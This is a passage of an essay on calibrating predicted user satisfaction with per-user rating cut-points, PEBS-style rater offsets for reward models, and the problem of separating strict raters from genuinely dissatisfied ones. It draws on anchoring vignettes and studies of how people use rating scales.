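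For satisfaction, each user would take the place of a hospital. The simplest version adds a constant for each user to the log-odds of the prediction and estimates how much the constants vary. A's constant is +1 and B's is −1 with the pooled 50% prediction, but both would be 0 with accurate personal cut-points. Users have far fewer ratings than hospitals have patients, so the variation between users is easier to estimate than any one user's constant.

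A cruder check, which needs no special model, is to sort users into strict and lenient groups by their earlier ratings and then test calibration on each group's later ratings. If the model predicts too much satisfaction for the strict group and too little for the lenient one, personal cut-points could reduce the error. Using the same ratings for sorting and testing would exaggerate the difference, since some users would be in the strict group only because their ratings happened to be low.

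### One curve for everybody, or one per group

Kweon, Kang and Yu (2022) studied this problem for recommender systems in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities with Personalized Ranking Models*. They note that one user might have a 30% chance of liking the third item on their list and another user a 90% chance. Their method leaves the ranking model unchanged and fits a curve that turns its scores into probabilities. The simplest curve, Platt scaling, is σ(bs + c), which is equivalent to a shared cut-point at −c/b on the score line. They added a term in s² or log s to let the curve rise at different rates on its two sides.

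They also corrected for users never seeing most items by giving more weight to recorded interactions with obscure items. They tested the curves on 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. For one ranking model, putting the raw scores through a plain logistic function gave a calibration error of 30.2%. Fitting a curve with Platt scaling accounted for almost all of the improvement, reducing the error to 1.0%. The correction for unseen items reduced it to 0.7%, and the s² term to 0.6%.

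These errors are averages over all users, and every user has the same curve. Users like only about 10% of items in such datasets, so even a constant prediction of 10% would have a small error. Most of these ranking models also learn by comparing items for the same user, which doesn't determine how one user's scores relate to another's, as with Ann and Ben. Kweon and colleagues describe a user whose top five songs all have high probabilities and another whose top five all have low ones. Their tests don't establish whether the probabilities were right for either user.

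Manderscheid and Lee (2024), in *Predicting Customer Satisfaction by Replicating the Survey Response Distribution*, fitted separate cut-points for groups. They work at Dialpad, which makes call-centre software. On average, only 8% of callers in their data answer the satisfaction survey, so a language model estimates the probability of low satisfaction from each call's transcript. Four cut-points then turn this probability into a rating from 1 to 5. A random search chooses cut-points so that the predicted ratings match the survey's average, share of satisfied callers and overall distribution.

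Manderscheid and Lee compared one set of thresholds for all call centres with a separate set for each, using about 892,000 calls with survey answers. Separate thresholds predicted a centre's average rating better once it had about 200 survey responses, and the common set did better below that. For the share of satisfied callers, neither kind of fitted threshold beat the original model except at centres with more than 1,000 responses. They suggest switching from common to separate thresholds at 200 responses. Partial pooling would make the switch gradual and might make separate thresholds useful with fewer responses.

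Matching the survey distribution is also a weaker target than calibration, because a model can match it perfectly while giving the fives to the wrong calls.

### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each rater

The most direct test of personal calibration for a reward model comes from Raj (2026), in *PEBS*. The method fits a straight line for each rater instead of cut-points:

rating = α_u × reward + β_u + noise

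The offset β_u is higher for generous raters. The slope α_u is how many points a user's rating rises for each unit of reward. The line places the cut-point for a rating of 75 at a reward of (75 − β_u) / α_u. Changing the offset shifts all of a user's cut-points together, and changing the slope stretches or squeezes the gaps between them by the same factor. Like the bias in Matchbox, neither can widen one band while narrowing another.

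The data come from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons from PRISM, froze it, and fitted a line to the ratings of each of the 1,394 people who had given at least six ratings. Raj then partially pooled the slopes and offsets, using simple formulas and no further training.

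In the test, a line fitted to four-fifths of a person's ratings predicted the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn. The table gives the root mean squared error in rating points.

| Method | Error | Change from pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own predictions | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One pooled line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate line for each person | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 | −8.6% |

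The offset accounts for most of the improvement. Personal offsets, which capture how generously each person usually rates, reduced the error by 7.46% on their own, while personal slopes, which capture how strongly each person's ratings follow the reward, reduced it by only 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses.

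An error of 23 points is still large, but the offsets, with an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points, could matter a good deal for decisions. Suppose a response has a predicted rating of 70 for the average person, and a rating of at least 75 counts as satisfied. With normally distributed errors, the chance of satisfaction is 42% for the average person, 60% for someone whose offset is 11 points higher, and 25% for someone whose offset is 11 points lower. Raj didn't test probabilities like these. Root mean squared error measures how close predicted ratings are to actual ones, so the result shows more accurate rating predictions but only suggests better calibration in the sense used here.

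### How many ratings does PEBS need?

With partial pooling, personal lines did better than the pooled line once a person had given 5 ratings. Without partial pooling, they needed 20 ratings just to match the pooled line. This is plausible given the estimated variances. The noise in single ratings has a standard deviation of 23.5, so a person's own offset gets a weight of about 0.5 after 5 ratings and about 0.8 after 20.

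When a person had given around three ratings, partial pooling did worse than the pooled line, probably because the weights were wrong. Raj attributes the result to the trade-off between bias and variance, but with the right weight, partial pooling can't do worse on average than ignoring the person's ratings. The method has to estimate a slope and an offset from three points, and if the three responses have nearly the same reward, the slope is almost arbitrary. Raj recommends using the pooled line until a person has given five ratings.

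Random splits also slightly overstate the method's gain. Predicting people's later ratings from their earlier ones lowered the gain from 8.6% to 7.6%, and holding out whole conversations lowered it to 5.9%. The last figure is probably the best guide to performance on a new conversation, because ratings within one conversation tend to be similar. On that test, P-GenRM, a method that groups similar users and uses more computation for each prediction, gained 8.1%.

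Partial pooling lowered the error for 71.9% of people and raised it for 28.1%. Some of those increases must be due to chance, since many people had only a few ratings to test on. But pooling also makes predictions worse for people with few ratings and unusual habits. Raj recommends checking such people separately when decisions depend on them.

Demographic groups would not be a good substitute for a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

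The method also worked on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful responses were. Its error was 9.7% lower than the pooled line's. In another public dataset, grouping the ratings by author gave an improvement of only 1.2%. So the benefit depends heavily on how much the people in a dataset differ.

### Why pair accuracy can't change

None of this helps a reward model choose between two responses for the same person. If the first response has a higher reward than the second and α_u is positive, then

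α_u × r_1 + β_u > α_u × r_2 + β_u

The order stays the same for every pair, so neither the share of pairs in the right order nor the winner of best-of-N selection can change. In Raj's test, pair accuracy was 68.34% both with and without personal lines. One of the 1,394 people had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't affect the result. Level cut-points also preserve the order, because σ(s − c_u) always rises with s. A developer who tested personal cut-points only on a benchmark like RewardBench would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that they were useless.

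A user's own cut-points can change how users rank by their predicted chance of being satisfied. In the opening example, the pooled model gives A and B the same chance, whereas personal cut-points give A a much higher one. This helps a service decide whom to send a recommendation to. Accuracy can also change when ties count as an answer, because a person's gap cut-points determine which gaps are ties. The personal model of university choices gained most of its accuracy this way.

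The predicted probability of a choice can also change, but only through the slope, because the offset cancels in the Bradley–Terry probability, σ(α_u(r_1 − r_2)). Raj reports a 5.7% lower Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs, with almost no change for the typical pair, and attributes the improvement to a minority of users with unusual offsets. Since offsets cancel, the improvement must come from the slopes. Users with unusual offsets might also have unusual slopes, but the correlation between the two was only 0.09.

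The same reasoning casts doubt on a further experiment. Raj relabelled preference pairs using the corrected rewards, trained new language models on them with DPO, and found pair accuracy 8.8 and 12.9 points higher on people the models hadn't seen. But a correction that never changes which response in a pair has the higher reward gives the same binary labels as the uncorrected rewards. Unless the relabelling also used the size of the gap between the two rewards, the gain probably came from replacing people's labels with the reward model's rather than from personal calibration.

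### What would graded comparisons need?

Raj also derived a formula that uses a small pilot sample to forecast the gain. Its inputs are the variation between raters, the noise in their ratings and the number of ratings from each rater. On four datasets, the forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. But on MultiPref, whose annotators compared pairs on a five-step scale, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, and the actual gain was 0.47%.

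*PEBS* explains this by noting that five-step answers break the assumption of normally distributed variation. That is probably right about the forecast, but there is a simpler reason to expect a small gain. An annotator's general generosity applies to both items in a comparison and cancels out, so the only offset left is a habit of favouring the first or second position. Comparisons therefore largely lack the component that produced most of the gain on PRISM.

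People can still differ in where a tie ends and where "much better" begins. A user's slope captures part of this, since it is steeper for people who readily give extreme answers. But it can't represent someone who calls a wide range of comparisons ties and everything outside that range "much better".

For an ordinal version, Raj suggests a beta-binomial or Student-t model. A beta-binomial model treats a grade as a number of successes out of four. This keeps predictions within the scale, but the model has no separate parameter for the width of a person's tie band. A Student-t model allows more extreme values but still treats the grades' numeric codes as distances. Symmetric cut-points for each annotator, fitted to a frozen reward model's gaps as in the previous section, would suit the problem better.

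To measure what personal cut-points add to a reward model, a test should compare the log scores of personal and common cut-points on held-out answers. It should use log scores because an error calculated from the grades' numeric codes depends on how someone numbered the grades. MultiPref would be a good dataset for this test, since the straight-line method has already failed on it.

### Predicting satisfaction with a conversation

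Systems that estimate satisfaction with chatbots often use the same cut-points for every user. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), for instance, computes a satisfaction score for a conversation and labels the user neutral if the score lies between −k and k.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, describe each user's boundaries between ratings in words. Their data come from Chinese speakers who planned recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study with an AI assistant and rated each of its turns from 1 to 5. The evaluation covered 6,474 turns from 90 users' conversations. To predict a user's ratings on one kind of task, a language model first reads that user's rated conversations about the other kinds. It then writes a summary that includes the user's average rating and what separates a 3 from a 4, and a 4 from a 5, for that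 user. A second step uses the summary to rate each new turn.

They then adjust the predicted ratings in one of two ways. The mean shift adds a constant that makes the average prediction equal the user's past average rating, much like the offset in PEBS. The other method ranks all the new turns and assigns ratings in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. If 20% of a user's past ratings were 3 or lower, the lowest-ranked 20% of the new turns also get ratings of 3 or lower.

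The next table shows what each step added for a subset of 20 users. Quadratic-weighted kappa measures how well the predictions agree with the users' actual ratings. F1 for dissatisfaction combines the share of flagged turns that users rated 3 or less with the share of turns rated 3 or less that the system flagged.

| Version | Kappa | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No summary of the user | 0.07 | 0.05 |
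| Summary | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Summary and mean shift | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Summary and past proportions | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Across all 90 users, the full system had a kappa of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.20 and 0.30 for the best judges without information about the user. These scores are modest. About 16% of turns in the whole dataset had a rating of 3 or less, so flagging every turn would give an F1 of about 0.27, higher than that of several competing methods.

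Much of the agreement may come from knowing the user's habits rather than judging the response. Copying the user's rating of a similar past turn gave a kappa of 0.30. Wang, Guo and colleagues define a stricter measure that first subtracts each user's average from both the predictions and the ratings, but their main results use the ordinary one.

Reusing past proportions is also not calibration in the probabilistic sense. The method produces a single rating for each turn, with no chance of satisfaction attached. It needs a whole batch of turns to rank, so it can't judge one answer as it arrives. And if the assistant improved until every answer delighted the user, the method would still hand out the old share of low ratings. (To compare new language models, the benchmark avoids this last problem by converting scores according to a fixed reference set.)

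Applying an increasing map to predicted scores can correct their level but not a poor ranking, because it leaves each user's answers in the same order. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that people considered personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models acting as judges gave the personalised answers inflated scores. Shifting the mean would remove that inflation on average. But the judges also agreed poorly with people about which answers were good, and reward models trained on people's ratings correlated only modestly with those ratings.

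### Two groups instead of one curve per user

*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) divides users into a majority and a minority. It uses 1,300 emotional support conversations in which the person seeking help regularly rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars. A user is in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings are four or five stars. Minority users account for 18.6% of the conversations.

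A new user's group is unknown, so the method trains two language models and assigns each user to the one that better predicts the user's conversations. It then retrains each model on the users assigned to it and repeats the process. In the best version, this raised the average F1 for high and low satisfaction from 0.55 to 0.76 on the validation data.

The models seem to have learned mostly how often their group is satisfied. In one version, F1 for low satisfaction in the majority fell from 0.21 to 0, so the model didn't correctly identify a single low rating there. In the minority, F1 for high satisfaction fell from 0.49 to 0.18. Predicting "satisfied" for nearly everyone in one group and "dissatisfied" for nearly everyone in the other would give a similar pattern. Knowing how often each group is satisfied is useful, but two cut-points, one for each group, might supply most of that information.

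The gain was also smaller in the complete system, which used the two models to guide reinforcement learning. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.61 in that same version. In the version with the most detailed reasoning, it reached 0.59, compared with 0.61 for ordinary reinforcement learning without the groups. As in most of this work, the measures assess the predicted category, not the probability.

### Putting ratings and comparisons together

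Asking users may be the simplest way to learn more about their satisfaction. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do. The comparison can use only the small minority of films that people later watched and rated. Of 16,490 guesses about better-known films, 496 led to a rating. The study reweights its data to allow for this selection. Users can't guess their rating of a chatbot's answer before it is written, but they could say in advance what a good answer would need.

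Ratings of conversations are scarce and expensive, but choices between two responses are often easier to collect. *PAIRSAT* (2025) trains one model on both to predict satisfaction as a number within a fixed range. One loss penalizes errors in predicting the user's rating, and another penalizes scoring a rejected response above the accepted one. Training on both kinds of data gave better predictions than training on ratings alone.

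A few ratings from each user would show that Ben is less satisfied than Ann, which their identical comparisons can't show. However, *PAIRSAT* treats ratings as points on a continuous scale, so it assumes how far apart they are.

An ordinal version would use the same scores in two likelihoods, one with the user's level cut-points for ratings and one with the user's gap cut-points for comparisons. Training would minimise the sum of the two losses. A user with many comparisons but only three or four ratings would still get a personal predicted chance of satisfaction. Partial pooling would keep that user's level cut-points close to the average until more ratings arrived.

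## Can a strict rater be told apart from a dissatisfied one?

Suppose Ben gives a chatbot's answers two stars where Ann gives four. He may like the answers less than Ann, or he may like them just as much but reserve four stars for exceptional answers. Personal cut-points predict his next rating equally well either way. But a developer who wants to help the users the chatbot serves worst needs to know which explanation is true, and can't determine that from Ben's ratings, however many he gives.

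### Two explanations with the same likelihood

In the ordered logit model, the chance that a response with score s gets k stars or fewer is σ(c_k − s), where c_k is Ann's cut-point above k stars. If Ben is stricter than Ann by 1, all his level cut-points are 1 higher than hers, and his chance is

σ((c_k + 1) − s)

If he is instead less satisfied than Ann by 1, all his scores are 1 lower, and his chance is

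σ(c_k − (s − 1))

Raising all of a user's cut-points by 1 (a stricter rater) or lowering all of their scores by 1 (a less satisfied one) makes the probability of a rating at or below k equal to σ(c_k − s + 1), so any set of ratings is equally likely under both explanations. For example, if an answer scores 1 for Ann and her cut-point between three and four stars is 0, she gives it at least four stars 73% of the time. Ben does so 50% of the time if his score is also 1 but his cut-point is 1, or if his cut-point is also 0 but his score is 0.

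If a model includes both a score offset and a cut-point shift for every user, partial pooling will produce an estimate of each, but the priors determine the split between them. If the cut-point shifts have four times the prior variance of the score offsets, the model attributes 80% of Ben's difference to strictness, whatever his ratings are.

Comparisons have a similar problem with preference strength. Let b be the size of the noise in a user's judgements, so that the chance of grade k or below is σ((c_k − s)/b), where s is now the score gap. Doubling the gap, the cut-points and the noise together leaves these probabilities unchanged. The ordered logit model avoids the problem by setting b to 1 for everyone, so it measures each user's gaps and cut-points in units of that user's own noise.

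Suppose Carla chooses short answers over long ones 88% of the time, and Dan chooses long ones 73% of the time. With b = 1 for both, Carla's gap is 2 and Dan's is 1, so Carla seems to care twice as much. But if Dan's judgements are three times as noisy as Carla's, his gap is 3 in her units, and he cares more than she does. Grades could separate a wide gap from low noise if everyone had the same cut-points, but not if each person has their own, because those cut-points can scale with the gap.

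Even the spacing of the cut-points depends partly on assumptions about how underlying satisfaction is distributed. Fabian et al. (2024) show that if reported satisfaction is normally distributed, an ordered probit model that assumes underlying satisfaction is normal implies that people use the scale linearly.

Longer rankings can't distinguish a strict rater from a dissatisfied one, because adding a constant to all of a user's scores leaves the rankings unchanged, just as it does pairwise choices. They help with a different problem. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that when annotators have different tastes, estimating how those tastes are distributed requires rankings of at least three responses rather than pairwise choices.

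### When does the difference matter?

Telling a strict rater from a dissatisfied one matters little for predicting another answer on the same scale, because the prediction uses only the difference between cut-point and score. It could matter more if the developer changes the form. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that people's judgements reflect the interface as well as their preferences. A rater who is only strict about stars may not seem strict on a form that asks whether the answer solved their problem, whereas a dissatisfied rater should answer less favourably on both forms.

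The difference matters a great deal when comparing how well off people are. If Carla and Dan share an assistant that must give everyone either short or long answers, adding their gaps with b = 1 favours short answers by 2 to 1. If Dan's noise is three times Carla's, the same choices favour long answers by 3 to 2.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, has one of the lowest rates. People in the United States report even higher rates than people in Kerala for the same illnesses. A government that directed health spending by these reports would neglect Bihar.

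### Assuming that everyone values the items alike

One way to separate strictness from dissatisfaction is to assume that each item has the same value for everybody. Any difference between users' ratings of the same item must then come from their rating habits.

Poddar, Hsu and Lee (2017), in *Quantifying Aspect Bias in Ordinal Ratings using a Bayesian Approach*, apply this idea to hotels and restaurants. They assume that each place has one true quality for each aspect, such as service or value, and that each group of users has a bias that raises or lowers its ratings of that aspect. On TripAdvisor data, including the biases reduced the root mean squared error from 1.47 to 1.00 stars.

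Poddar and colleagues interpret a negative bias as a sign of importance, so they assume that a guest who rates cleanliness harshly cares a lot about it. But it could also mean that the guest rarely gives five stars for cleanliness, or that hotels keep giving them dirty rooms. Better predictions can't show which interpretation is right, because the model would make the same predictions under all of them.

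Villemaud and colleagues use a stronger version of the assumption to calculate how many users are needed to rank n items. In their model, users differ only in the unknown threshold above which they like an item, so a user who likes very few items is strict by definition. Each item has a score between 0 and 1, and the answers contain no noise.

Each new user can split at most one group of items in two. A perfect ranking requires a threshold between every pair of neighbouring items, and Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of users needed is infinite for any number of items. If thresholds are spread evenly, separating two items that are a distance d apart requires 1/d users on average. When scores fall at random, very small distances are common enough to make the average of 1/d infinite. About n log n users would be enough for n evenly spaced items.

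They therefore ask how close a ranking can get with a limited number of users. They take the two most different rankings that the answers still allow, and add up how many places each item moves between them. With m users, and m much larger than n, the expected total is about

(2n²/m) × D

where D measures how poorly the thresholds match the scores and equals 1 when the two have the same distribution. To keep the total constant as n grows, m must grow in proportion to n². The next table applies their results to 100 items, with scores and thresholds both spread evenly.

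| Users | Total places still in doubt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 100 | about 130 |
| 1,000 | about 18 |
| 10,000 | about 2 |

A total of 2 means that the order of one pair of neighbouring items is still undetermined. The thresholds of the first 100 users separate most of the items, and progress then slows because few new thresholds fall between items that are still in the same group.

This model needs far fewer comparisons than ratings, because any user can say which of two items is better. A sorting algorithm needs on the order of n log n comparisons, or several hundred for 100 items. Each of the 10,000 users in the table would have to give at least one rating, and in practice several. Villemaud and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds each user's threshold by binary search and then queries the user only about items close to it, which takes roughly log n ratings per user.

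Unknown thresholds increase the number of ratings needed, but a fine ranking requires thresholds to vary, because equally strict users would all divide the items in the same place. The thresholds also have to fall in the same range as the items' scores. If all the items score in the top half of the range and thresholds are spread evenly over the whole range, D is 2, and the same precision takes twice as many users. A company that trained all its annotators to the same standard would make their ratings easier to compare but lose some detail in the ranking.

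Several assumptions limit the result. A scale with k levels gives each user k − 1 thresholds, which reduces the number of users needed by a factor of k − 1. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise and differences in taste to make ranking harder. Noise would also help in one way, because even equally strict users would like the better of two items slightly more often, but detecting a small difference in rates takes many ratings. The figure for comparisons also assumes that people can tell any two items apart. Real users see some items as tied and choose inconsistently between similar ones, so ranking would take more comparisons than n log n suggests.

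Even here, the scores have no fixed spacing, because applying the same increasing function to all scores and thresholds leaves every like unchanged. The model can rank users by strictness only because it rules out dissatisfaction by assumption.

### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues relax the assumption that people's own situations are alike by asking each person to rate themselves and several imaginary people, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. If Ben is strict, he should rate the people in the vignettes lower than Ann does, but if he is only dissatisfied with his own answers, his vignette ratings should match hers.

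A simplified version of their model, without noise, shows how the correction works. It sets the level of one vignette to 0 and of a better one to 1, and then calculates

corrected level = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Suppose Ann rates her own experience 60 out of 100 and the two vignettes 40 and 80. Her corrected level is 0.5. Ben rates his own experience 30 and the vignettes 10 and 30, so his corrected level is 1. He is better off than Ann, although his rating is half of hers. Two vignettes are enough to correct for both how high a person's ratings are and how far apart they are.

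King and colleagues tried the method on a question about how much say people have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. All five vignettes were about people without clean drinking water. They ranged from Alison, who supports an opposition candidate likely to win on the issue, to Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". The survey covered 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party.

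On the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents. An ordered probit model with one set of cut-points put the difference at 0.67 standard deviations of the noise. Adding the vignettes reversed the difference, putting Mexican respondents 0.36 higher, because Chinese respondents had much lower cut-points. They would describe as "a little say" a level of influence that Mexican respondents would call none. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below Moses.

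The reversal fits what is known about the two governments, but no independent measure of political influence was available to confirm it. King and colleagues did have an independent measure in a second study, which asked people in China and Slovakia how well they could recognise someone across a road and gave half of them an eye test. The test showed clearly worse vision in China. The uncorrected answers showed no difference between the countries, but after correction they showed worse vision in China by 0.46 standard deviations.

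Their full statistical model lets the cut-points depend on measured characteristics such as country, age and education. This saves money because only some respondents need to rate the vignettes. But two people with the same measured characteristics get the same cut-points, so correcting for Ben's own strictness would require Ben to rate vignettes himself.

### Do people understand the vignettes alike?

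For a chatbot, a vignette might read: "Priya asked for a summary of a contract. The summary was accurate but left out a deadline. How satisfied is she?" The method needs two assumptions about the answer.

Response consistency means people judge Priya by the standards they apply to themselves. It fails if Ben rates his own answers harshly and hers generously. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of quality in the story, apart from random error. It fails if a lawyer considers a missing deadline a disaster and a student considers it a small slip.

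King and colleagues found a failure of this kind while planning a health question about a person who can run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be odd or mentally ill, so they rated that person less healthy than someone who could run only five.

Formal tests have had mixed results. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, used objective measures of health to check the vignette ratings of older people in England. They rejected both assumptions for physical and for mental functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested adults over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, which is a problem because the method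 was originally meant for such comparisons. Within countries, vignette equivalence held mainly in the African ones and failed mainly in the Asian ones.

*Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency* describes a more direct test. People first describe and rate their own health. In a later interview, they rate vignettes that are in fact descriptions of themselves. If they use the same standards for both, the two sets of ratings should not differ systematically. A developer could run a similar test by asking users to rate anonymous versions of their own past conversations, provided the users didn't recognise them.

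Image vignettes may leave less room for interpretation than text vignettes. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed them in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* because text vignettes take time and often violate the method's assumptions.

### How much do people's habits differ?

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured scale use with questions that had no personal content. They asked 3,358 online workers in the United States to rate the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on a map, all from 0 to 100. The workers also rated vignettes and their own well-being. Since everyone saw the same images, consistent differences between workers' visual ratings should mostly reflect scale use.

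People who rated the shapes higher also tended to rate their own lives somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for vignettes. Vignettes may capture more of people's habits in using the rating scale, but they may also pick up real differences in well-being. Benjamin and colleagues told people to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same, so a happy person's rating of a vignette could partly reflect their own happiness. A version without this instruction gave nearly the same correlations, which suggests that people may fill in missing details from their own lives even when they aren't told to.

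Two numbers per person described scale use well, one that shifts all of a person's ratings up or down and one that stretches or squeezes them, much like the offset and slope in PEBS. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question. Having people rate circles could therefore correct for much of their general habit, but not for habits specific to judging chatbots.

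Correcting for scale use barely changed how life satisfaction was related to characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the same relationships for anxiety. People's scale use differed less around the typical life satisfaction rating than around the typical anxiety rating. Inequality changed most, with the variance of well-being between people falling by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues removed both differences in scale use and random error.

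As an objective check, the study also asked people to rate their height and weight from 0 to 100 and then give them in ordinary units. Correcting the ratings for scale use brought them closer to the real measurements.

Survey researchers call such habits response styles. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, some give low ones, and others prefer the extremes or the middle. Benjamin and colleagues found that age, income, education and religiousness all predicted scale use, but people within the same group still differed a lot. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that less educated people were more likely to use only a few values on a life-satisfaction scale, which made the benefits of education look smaller than they were.

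Rating habits also change. When Benjamin and colleagues surveyed people again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variance in how widely people spread their ratings had persisted, but only about half of the variance in how high they rated. A correction for strictness may therefore go out of date within months. In *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, however, patients' ratings of the same vignettes changed little over time.

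Recent experience also affects ratings, as in the anchoring that Stern and colleagues describe. In range-frequency theory, a broader account from psychology, a rating depends on the range of items a person has seen and on how common each kind was. Someone who has just read ten excellent answers may therefore give a good one three stars, and the rating alone doesn't show whether their standard rose or the answer really disappointed them.

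### What can repeated ratings show?

Repeated ratings of the same exchange show how much of a rating is chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person in PRISM, the dataset used to test PEBS. In 20% of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

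Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which ratings of identical content differed by 15 points or more. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to report. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person's rating of a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model was 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These cases were selected for disagreement, so they don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. They suggest that noise depends on the content, and that one noise level per user is too simple.

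Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that parameters for each annotator could account for inconsistencies in their answers. They reply that an answer that reflects no preference needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. Personal cut-points would fit a number to both kinds of answer without distinguishing them.

Repeated ratings can't separate strictness from dissatisfaction, because both persist from one rating to the next. They also can't detect people who understand the question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check.

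Removing inconsistent annotators can introduce bias. In PluriHarms, more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and excluding the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency leads to more permissive judgements. But someone who rates almost everything above 90 can't contradict themselves by 15 points very often, so strict raters may look consistent partly because they are near the top of the scale. Filtering out inconsistent annotators could therefore remove lenient people rather than careless ones.

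Repeating a vignette is more informative than repeating a question about the user's own experience. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* treats a change in the average rating of identical vignettes as a change in people's frame of reference. If the average stays the same but individuals' ratings move in both directions, the ratings are unreliable. For example, if Ben's ratings of a chatbot fall over a year while his ratings of the same vignettes don't change, his satisfaction has probably fallen.

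### Do dissatisfied users leave?

Users' behaviour provides evidence that doesn't depend on the rating scale. Ghafouri and colleagues list predicting actual choices as one mark of a genuine preference. Ben should keep using the chatbot about as much as Ann does if he is strict but content, and be more likely to leave if he is dissatisfied.

But users also differ in how low their satisfaction must fall before they leave. This cut-point depends on the alternatives, the price and the effort of switching. An employee whose company provides only one assistant may be miserable with it and still use it every day. We can infer dissatisfaction from leaving only if these circumstances are unrelated to how strictly people rate.

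If that holds, a developer can estimate how much of the variation between users' ratings reflects real differences in satisfaction. Suppose that when a user's average rating falls by 10 points, their chance of leaving that month rises by 4 percentage points, but that users whose ratings are usually 10 points lower than other people's are only 1 percentage point more likely to leave. About a quarter of the variance in people's usual ratings would then reflect satisfaction, and the rest would be habit. This calculation also assumes that changes in one user's ratings are real changes in satisfaction, and that strictness is unrelated to satisfaction. The estimate applies to users as a group, so Ben could still be an exception.

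### Removing a habit or erasing a complaint

The case for correcting ratings is strongest when people have learned to expect little. Without a correction, a service that helps whoever complains most will favour demanding users over those who are used to being badly served. Sen's example suggests how large this error can be, and King and colleagues' eye test shows that a correction can recover a real difference that didn't show in the raw answers. Leaving ratings alone assumes that everybody uses the scale in the same way, and the circles in Benjamin and colleagues' survey are good evidence against that.

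The argument against correcting for strictness is that a low rating may reflect real dissatisfaction. Suppose a chatbot handles one language badly. Speakers of that language give it 65 out of 100 on average, and everyone else gives it 80. If the developer subtracts each user's average to remove strictness, both groups average zero and the difference in satisfaction disappears from the data. Benjamin and colleagues make the same objection to standardising each person's answers, because this mixes differences in scale use with real differences in what people report.

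Anchors can reduce this problem but don't remove it. If speakers of the badly served language rate a common set of vignettes 64 and everyone else rates them 70, then 6 of the 15 points are rating habit and 9 are a real difference in satisfaction, provided both groups see the same quality in the vignettes. The economist Angus Deaton doubts that people can fully imagine a situation unlike their own. Users who have had many bad answers may rate a vignette lower because they expect the person in it to run into further trouble. Some of the 6 points would then reflect real dissatisfaction.

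A developer who only wants to predict a user's next rating doesn't need to separate strictness from dissatisfaction, because both affect the rating. For deciding whom to help, subtracting each user's average rating is the worst option, because it treats every lasting difference between users as a difference in strictness. A correction based on vignettes or other items that all users rate is easier to defend, especially if the developer also reports the uncorrected ratings. If speakers of the badly served language have lower corrected and uncorrected ratings and also leave more often, strictness becomes a much less likely explanation.
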